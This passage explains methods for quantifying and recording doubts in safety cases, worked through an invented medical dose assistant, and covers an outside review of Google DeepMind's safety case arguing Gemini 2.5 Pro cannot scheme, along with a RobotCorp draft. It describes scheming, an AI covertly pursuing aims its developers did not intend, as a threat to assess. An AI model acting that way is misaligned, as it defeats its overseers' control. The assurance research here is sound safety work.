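If an argument puts the chance of X at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, the last term probably matters far more than the one-in-a-billion figure. Bishop and his colleagues use the same formula but set P(X | not A) to 1, while Ord and his co-authors leave it to be estimated.

For the dose assistant, it is far too cautious to assume a failure rate of 1 if a doubt is justified, because an assistant that gave only dangerous answers would not have got 2,985 of them past the experts. The company can instead estimate, for each doubt, what the rate would be if that doubt were justified. The rates below are again invented, though 1.2% is generously high for a lucky sample, because at that rate 15 or fewer dangerous answers would occur in less than one in 10,000 samples. The table treats the doubts as mutually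 exclusive.

| What is wrong | Chance | Dangerous answers in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.5% | 0.77% | 0.705% |
| Lucky sample | 5% | 1.2% | 0.060% |
| Real use differs | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| Experts missed too many | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| Too many leaked questions | 0.5% | 2% | 0.010% |
| **Total** | | | **0.92%** |

The doubts are the same, but the overall figure falls from about 9% to under 1%. The difference comes entirely from the third column, so the values there need evidence. The filter for doses above an approved maximum would be good evidence, since it limits the damage whichever doubt turns out to be justified.

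### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experience with the system also rules out the worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby start from systems that may have no critical faults at all. Such a system can fail only if it is faulty, so

chance of failure = chance of failing if faulty × chance of being faulty.

They suggest that early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect assumed a fault and demanded tests showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If modest assurance work had justified 90% confidence that there was no fault, a test target of 1 in 100 would have given the same result. Meeting that target with 95% confidence takes 299 failure-free tests instead of 2,995. They admit that this argument is simplified, because a full treatment has to justify keeping the belief about whether a fault exists separate from the belief about the failure rate.

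Conservative Bayesian inference adds the test record to such a prior belief without requiring a complete prior distribution, which would be hard to defend. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proved that the worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a single failure rate q. With 90% prior confidence of no fault and r failure-free demands, the chance of surviving n more is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

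[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^r].

For n = 10r, the chance of surviving is at least about 93%. Without any prior knowledge, the same record would justify only about a 9% chance. Regulators can apply the method in stages. A thousand test flights provide little evidence about the hundred million that an aircraft type may make in its lifetime, but they can support the first six months of operation with a small fleet, and those months then support the next six.

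The dose assistant is known to be imperfect, so nobody can start from a belief in zero faults. The same approach still works from the belief that its rate is at most 1%, held with 8.5% doubt. Suppose the company then marks 20 random answers from a pilot with patients and finds none dangerous. The worst case puts 91.5% of the belief at exactly 1% and the rest at a single higher rate q:

chance of a dangerous answer = [0.915 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.085 × q × (1 − q)²⁰] / [0.915 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.085 × (1 − q)²⁰].

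This reaches a maximum of 1.16% when q is about 6%, down from 9.4% before the pilot. After 100 clean answers, the maximum is 1.03%. The drop from 9.4% is so steep because even one safe answer rules out a 100% failure rate.

Twenty answers can reduce only doubts about problems that the pilot would expose. A clean result from the same experts does not reduce the 1% doubt about marks, and changes after the pilot also need separate treatment.

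### Corrections that pass alone and fail together

A company can account for a doubt by widening the limit, as with a bounded defeater, or by raising its estimate of the chance that the claim is false. Widened limits interact because each correction uses up margin that another may need. The earlier correction for 20 versions raises the dose limit from 0.77% to 0.98%, after which the claim fails if there is a single wrong mark or another small fault.

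| Fault | Limit with this fault alone | Limit after also correcting for 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| One missed dangerous answer | 0.81% | 1.03% |
| 10% of questions leaked, with no dangerous answers among them | 0.85% | 1.09% |
| 0.1% of use is a new kind of question, always answered dangerously | 0.87% | 1.08% |

The checks must also share the permitted error. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence overall and relies on four statistical results: the count of dangerous answers, a second panel's re-marking, a search for leaked questions and a pilot. If the 5% error is divided equally, each result can be wrong at most 1.25% of the time. The next table gives the largest number of dangerous answers among 3,000 that would still support the claim.

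| Correction | Error allowed for the count | Most dangerous answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 |
| Four results share the 5% | 1.25% | 17 |
| 20 versions tried | 0.25% | 15 |
| Both | 0.0625% | 13 |

With both corrections, the claim fails if the company tried 15 versions, even if the re-marking, the search and the pilot find no problem. It holds for at most 6 versions, compared with 26 when the count used the whole 5%. Adding good checks can make the claim fail, so the company should decide which ones it needs before it divides the error. Equal shares are rarely best. A pilot usually costs less to enlarge than the experts' marking, so it can take a smaller share.

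### Counting eliminated doubts

Every figure for a residual doubt in these calculations came from somebody's judgment. One way to avoid such judgments is to count doubts, as Goodenough and colleagues do with their Baconian probability, in which 12 eliminated doubts out of 13 score 12|13. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, argues that Cohen, who devised the measure, meant his figures as ranks instead. Each field of enquiry has its own list of tests, sorted by how likely each is to refute a hypothesis, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis with rank 4 has passed the four most important tests, and the number 4 indicates only its place in the order.

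Counting the removed doubts and ranking them by Cohen's method can give opposite comparisons. Suppose two companies work from the same list of 13 doubts, sorted by importance. One has removed the top three, and the other has removed the bottom ten. Counting gives 3|13 and 10|13, so the second company seems better placed. Cohen's method gives the first company rank 3 and the second rank 0.

Graydon's own example of unequal doubts is a test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Each counts as one doubt, even though they differ in importance. Goodenough and his co-authors knew that defeaters differ in this way, but replied that developers would leave out trivial ones. They also advised readers to look at the number of defeaters remaining instead of the fraction removed. Graydon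 objects that two honest analysts can still arrive at different counts, as with the program's two paths and four blocks. He found no empirical study showing that the counts are useful anyway, and he recommends giving them another name.

Cohen's ranks are still useful because a hypothesis earns a higher rank only by surviving a new kind of circumstance, whereas a larger sample raises statistical confidence. The dose company could mark another 30,000 pharmacists' questions without its hypothesis rising in rank.

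### Belief functions and the NASA review

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's belief functions let an assessor leave part of a judgment open. A piece of evidence might be 70% sufficient for a claim and 10% insufficient, with 20% undecided. In a NASA review, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence, most of them based on belief functions or Bayesian networks. For each, they tried to reproduce the inventors' example and then alter it to look for an implausible result. They found one for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example that they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

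One technique, by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, combines several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Write S, I and U for the sufficient, insufficient and undecided shares, with subscripts for the two pieces. The combined sufficiency is

(S₁S₂ + S₁U₂ + U₁S₂) / (1 − S₁I₂ − I₁S₂).

The reviewers considered a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification is rated 0.8 sufficient for each of the first 20. The last hazard has two items of evidence, rated (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

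1. These two combine to a sufficiency of 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.815.
2. The operating record then shows that the last hazard occurs far more often than its limit allows. The reviewers rate this record 0.05 sufficient, 0.90 insufficient and 0.05 undecided. Combining it with the rest lowers the sufficiency for the last hazard to 0.326.
3. For a claim about all hazards, the technique takes a weighted average, with equal weights in the inventors' example. The result is (20 × 0.800 + 0.326) / 21 ≈ 0.777.

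Without the operating record, the average would have been 0.801. The inventors' acceptance test compares sufficiency with the undecided share, which is 0.096 here, so the system passes even though its operating record shows that it is dangerous. Averaging is the flaw, because a well-controlled hazard does not compensate for an uncontrolled one.

In another technique, based on a Bayesian network, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

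Some evidence supported the techniques. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski had 31 master's students judge arguments and compared the judgments with the results of their own formulas. The two typically differed by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a verbal scale, about as much as two judgments by the same student. Graydon and Holloway called this encouraging, but noted that the experimenters had used the same data to set the formulas and to test them. They concluded that nobody had shown any of the twelve techniques to be trustworthy enough for a decision to release a critical system.

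Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe the review as finding fault with all twelve methods, suspect that the methods failed because they tried to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strongly to believe it. Their own method calculates confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound. This handles the 21-hazard example well, because the operating record would refute the claim about the last hazard, leaving the top claim unsupported, and nobody would go on to calculate confidence in it. The method also handles the incomplete hazard list, because its formulas never give a claim more confidence than its weakest side-claim.

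Their formulas have the opposite weakness. When the example has no bad operating record, multiplying the 21 confidences gives less than 1%, even though nothing is wrong with the system. Bloomfield and Rushby intended to try the review's examples once their tools were complete, and still described this as future work in their 2024 paper.

### Words instead of numbers

Diemert and Weber (2025) accept many of these criticisms and attribute part of the problem to false precision. A manager who hears "0.93 confidence" may conclude that the system has a 7% chance of failing. Their language, Certus, lets assessors write "high" or "very low" and represents each word by a fuzzy set, a set to which a number can partly belong. In their illustration, confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 is fully "high", and values a little outside that range are "high" to a lesser degree.

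The safety case then includes a rule for each step, for example that confidence in the claim is "low" if confidence in either piece of evidence is low, and "high" otherwise. Reviewers can read and dispute these rules, which is much harder with a formula for belief functions. Defeaters can also have degrees of confidence, so a doubt may be treated as unlikely without being dismissed.

Certus also has a ready-made rule that scores the seven standard words from 0 ("zero") to 6 ("certain"), with defeaters scoring negatively, then takes the average and rounds down. This brings back the NASA problem. If confidence is "very high" for 20 hazards and "zero" for the last, the average is 100 / 21 ≈ 4.8, which rounds down to 4, or "high". An author can avoid this by writing a rule that takes the worst score, but has to think of doing so. Diemert and Weber demonstrate the language on one automotive example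 and leave its formal definition to later work. For the dose claim, there is also no obvious way to combine words with the 0.77%, because "high" confidence in the marks does not give a number of dangerous answers to allow for.

### Declining to give a number

Graydon and Holloway argue that an untested number may be worse than an open judgment, because readers trust its apparent precision. This answers the objection they expected, that some number is better than none. Still, a decision to release implies that somebody considered the remaining doubt small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves expect the final decision to be a human judgment about the whole case.

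Even if the dose company cannot put a precise figure on a doubt, it can calculate how far a judgment would have to move to change the decision. In the table that gave 0.92%, the company judged that real use had a 2% chance of differing too much from the sample, and that 5% of answers would be dangerous if it did. With everything else unchanged, the total reaches 1% only if the 2% rises to about 3.8% or the 5% rises to about 8.8%. A reviewer who cannot say whether the chance is 2% or 3% can accept the result, but one who thinks it might be 10% has a reason to ask for a pilot.

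## Recording, reviewing and reopening the doubts

A reviewer can dispute the company's estimate of a 2% chance that real use differs too much from the sample only if the safety case shows where the figure came from. An entry such as "D9: patients' questions may change. Accepted." gives the reviewer nothing to dispute. Each entry has to show which premise the doubt challenges, how large the fault would have to be to invalidate the claim, what the company checked and what that check could have missed. It also has to show who accepted the remaining risk and what event would require another review.

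### Defeater Cards

*Defeater Cards*, by Usman Gohar and five colleagues at Iowa State University, proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. The team collected 46 papers by searching for work on defeaters in safety cases, following up the references and adding some guidance from neighbouring fields, such as the auditing of AI systems. Two members independently labelled what the papers contained about documentation and then settled their differences. From these labels and their own experience, the team derived 16 criteria. For example, a record should link each defeater to the version of the system where it was found, and it should preserve the challenges and replies, because a rejected argument can be as informative to an auditor as an accepted one.

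The card arranges the criteria under six questions: what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who examined it, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how the team is handling it. A header holds the date, version and status.

Gohar and colleagues filled in two cards as case studies. The first concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the sensors backing each other up, but the card records that badly calibrated sensors make correlated errors, and that combining the sensors amplifies those errors. The proposed remedy, which keeps the camera from pointing towards the sun, is not available on every drone, and the doubt remains open. The second card is for a circuit made of DNA strands that must detect the order in which its inputs arrive. Its status is "mitigated", although the card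 lists temperature and ageing chemicals as remaining risks.

The drone card also contains mistakes. It attaches the doubt to C3.2, although the paper's text attaches it to claim G1.2, and it counts delays of over 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit without explanation. Recording doubts on a form makes such mistakes easier to spot but does not prevent them.

Gohar and colleagues report that reviewers could understand the cards, but they left user studies to future work and did not measure whether reviewers find more faults with the cards, or whether the benefit is worth the time it takes to fill them in. The dose company could test this with little effort by planting the same faults in two copies of its safety case and giving the cards to only one group of reviewers.

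### A card for patients' changing questions

The table shows a completed card for doubt D9, which is that patients' questions may change after launch. In this example, the company has already made the assistant refuse questions about untested medicines and limited its claim to six months. The job titles and the refusal trial are invented. The template has no field for an owner or for the event that reopens a doubt, so the last two rows are additions.

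| Question | Entry for D9 |
|---|---|
| What? | Patients' questions, or the right answers to them, change after launch. This attacks the premise that questions in use come from the same source as the marked ones. |
| Why? | The claim fails if the rate of dangerous answers rises by a factor of more than 1.3, or if 0.23% of use is a new kind of question that the assistant always gets wrong. |
| Who? | A nurse raised the doubt. Two pharmacists and a statistician examined the evidence. |
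| When? | Gradually, as medicines and habits change, or overnight, when a guideline changes. |
| Where? | The tested version, for six months from launch, answering patients in one country who are not trying to provoke a dangerous answer. |
| How? | The assistant refused all 100 trial questions about untested medicines. Experts mark 500 random answers a week against current guidance. Remaining risk: a right answer may change while the question stays the same, and about 50 additional dangerous answers could reach patients in a week. Grade: minor, against a limit of 100 set before the review. |
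| Owner | The head of medicines information receives each weekly count. The medical director, who did not work on the assistant, accepted the remaining risk on 2 March. |
| Reopened by | 8 dangerous answers in one week's 500, or 21 in the latest 3,000; a new guideline or a changed strength for any covered medicine; the end of the six months. |

If the company allows a 2.5% chance of error for each result, the trial shows that at most 3.6% of questions about untested medicines get past the refusal rule. If such questions make up at most 2% of use, those that get past the rule account for at most 0.07% of all answers, which raises the limit from 0.82% to 0.89%. The 2% is an assumption, so it should be recorded on the card too.

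The two counts in the last row detect different changes. If the rate jumps to 3%, a week's 500 answers will contain at least 8 dangerous ones about 98% of the time. If it creeps up to 1%, they will do so only 13% of the time, but the latest 3,000 answers will contain at least 21 about 96% of the time. Both counts can also raise false alarms. If the true rate stays at 0.5%, the weekly count has about a 10% chance of reopening the doubt at least once in six months, and each full set of 3,000 has about an 8% chance. Marking is also a lot of work, since 500 answers a week for 26 weeks comes to 13,000, more than four times as many as in the original test.

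### Lists of easy doubts

A company can fill in every card correctly and still mislead the reader through its choice of doubts. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selecting defeaters to make a case look robust. Suppose the dose company listed thirteen defeaters, all of them variations on D3 (reworded questions) and D12 (a changed model). It could eliminate most of them in a few days by searching its files, without asking patients anything, and then report "13 of 13 resolved".

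The card for each doubt would look fine, so the reviewer has to start from the argument. Each of the seven premises should have at least one defeater, and at least one of those defeaters should describe a fault big enough to push the limit past 1%. The reviewer should also ask for the doubts the team raised and then dropped, with dates.

When nobody checks a safety case, the result is what safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They want the safety case to start with development and continue until the system goes out of service, so that it records the choices that made the system safe as well as the tests the system passed at the end of development.

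### An outside review of a published case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders examined the case with Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

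The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its scope, reviewed the logic of every step, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur and wrote three counter-cases. To check the logic, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work.

Many of their findings concerned scope. The case did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the claim covered only the AI model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it, and they built their own model of the system with eleven components. They were unsure whether the case had supported a real decision, but they judged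 it by the standard for a case that had.

Google DeepMind listed some defeaters of its own argument. It stated that the case would nevertheless hold in the near future, so the reviewers inferred that it had accepted the defeaters as residual risks. But it gave no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. An accepted doubt without a stated reason or a named decision-maker is hard to tell from one that nobody has dealt with. The case also had no assessment of confidence in its top claim. The reviewers did not attempt one because the argument was not yet sound.

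Two of the reviewers also assessed the test results formally, using Assurance 2.0's comparison of likelihoods. They gave verdicts in words instead of numbers because the likelihoods were subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but wrote that its outputs "were not directly useful". This is a reason for the dose company to use such a calculation to question the evidence, and to have reviewers do it only after they have checked scope and defeaters.

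The review is a weak test of Assurance 2.0 because nobody reviewed the same case by another method for comparison, and because Robin Bloomfield, who helped to invent Assurance 2.0, was on the team. Many of the concerns had already appeared in the first unstructured readings, at least when the reviewers pooled them, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more. The structured work mainly developed those concerns. When the reviewers went back to their first lists at the end, they found significant points that nobody had pursued, for example that a model might be able to scheme only partially. A review team should therefore keep a list of its first impressions and check that each has been followed up.

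The review is better evidence about reviewers' access to information. The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing hazards and system descriptions that Google DeepMind may already have had. They write that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information. Whoever reviews the dose assistant should therefore get the marking guide, the run logs and the definition of "dangerous" on the first day. The reviewers also recommend estimating the remaining risks before reading the developer's estimate, to avoid being influenced by it.

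### Eighteen defeaters, seventeen unresolved

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, started from the same Google DeepMind case. They drafted a safety case for an imagined company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working next to people. Their table lists 18 defeaters, with the target, status and severity of each. One is superseded and 17 are unresolved, six of them with high severity.

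This list of eighteen doubts is far more candid than a list of thirteen easy ones. But eleven of the eighteen are objections to the part of the argument that RobotCorp inherited from Google DeepMind, which the team intends to drop. Dropping that part would shorten the list to seven without making any robot safer.

One entry concerns the top claim, that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in three months. According to the table, nobody has derived that number or assessed confidence in it. The entry's severity is only "moderate", which seems too mild because the case divides the number among its branches. Harm without human malice gets 1 in 20,000 and scheming gets 1 in 40,000, so these targets are as unfounded as the overall number. Testing could not support the number directly either, because RobotCorp would need 29,956 three-month deployments without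 unacceptable harm to show it with 95% confidence, even if the deployments were independent.

The dose case has the same gap. None of the thirteen defeaters on its list is about whether the 1% limit is low enough, though at 10,000 questions a month it would allow 100 dangerous answers. The company has to add that doubt and record who decided that 100 was tolerable, and why.

The RobotCorp table has no columns for an owner or a reopening event. These omissions matter less in a draft, and the team was by then deciding whether to fund more work on the agent's controls, not whether to deploy it. A regulator could not use the table to decide on release.

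### The sentencing statement

The company's cards record the company's views. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the assessor finish with their own record, called a sentencing statement. In it, the assessor judges that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient for a judgement. The assessor also declares that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, and have actively explored doubts, considered biases and fallacies, and identified what evidence could disprove the case.

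That last item is the hardest to write without thinking. For the dose claim, an assessor might write:

- "I examined the marks, the log of test runs and the card for each doubt. I did not examine the training data of the model that the company licensed from another firm."
- "If the experts find 40 or more dangerous answers among 3,000 drawn at random from use, the claim is false. If they find between 21 and 39, it is unsupported."

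At a count of 40, the exact lower limit at 95% confidence rises just above 1%. An assessor who writes these numbers down before launch will find it harder to explain away a bad count afterwards.

A signature does not prove that the assessor understood anything. The RobotCorp team therefore suggests that decision-makers list what they do not understand and answer, for each item, how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. A hospital director who cannot follow the derivation of the binomial limit can rely on a statistician for it, as long as the statement gives the reason for trusting the statistician. But the director does need to know what the experts counted as dangerous, because the decision depends on it. The team also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone.

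### Events that reopen a doubt

An accepted doubt tends to stay accepted after the person who accepted it has left and the facts have changed. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case want every operational safety case to state which events force a reassessment, how the company will collect the data that reveals them, and under what conditions the case no longer holds. Google DeepMind's paper limited its claim to immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers considered this limit too informal because it had no measurable criterion.

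RobotCorp's draft is stricter. If anyone changes the model version, the software around it or the agent's permissions, the agent loses the right to add code to the product. It may still propose changes, but it can't add code again until the company has tested the new combination.

For the dose assistant, the events could be these:

| Event | Doubts that reopen |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model or its instructions | D12 (tested version on sale), and D6, D7 and D11, because the new version may have trained on the marked questions or react differently to tests |
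| It sells to a new country or group of patients | D2 (definition of "dangerous") and D8 (source of the questions) |
| A guideline or a medicine's strength changes | D9 |
| Somebody publishes a way round the refusals | D10 (persistent users) |
| A hospital reports its own count of dangerous answers | D13 (evidence against the claim itself) |

While any of these doubts is open, the top claim is unsupported, so the safety case should state how patients' questions will be handled in the meantime. The obvious arrangement is for a pharmacist to check every answer before the patient sees it. At 10,000 questions a month, that is about 330 answers a day, so the company has to arrange for enough pharmacists before launch.
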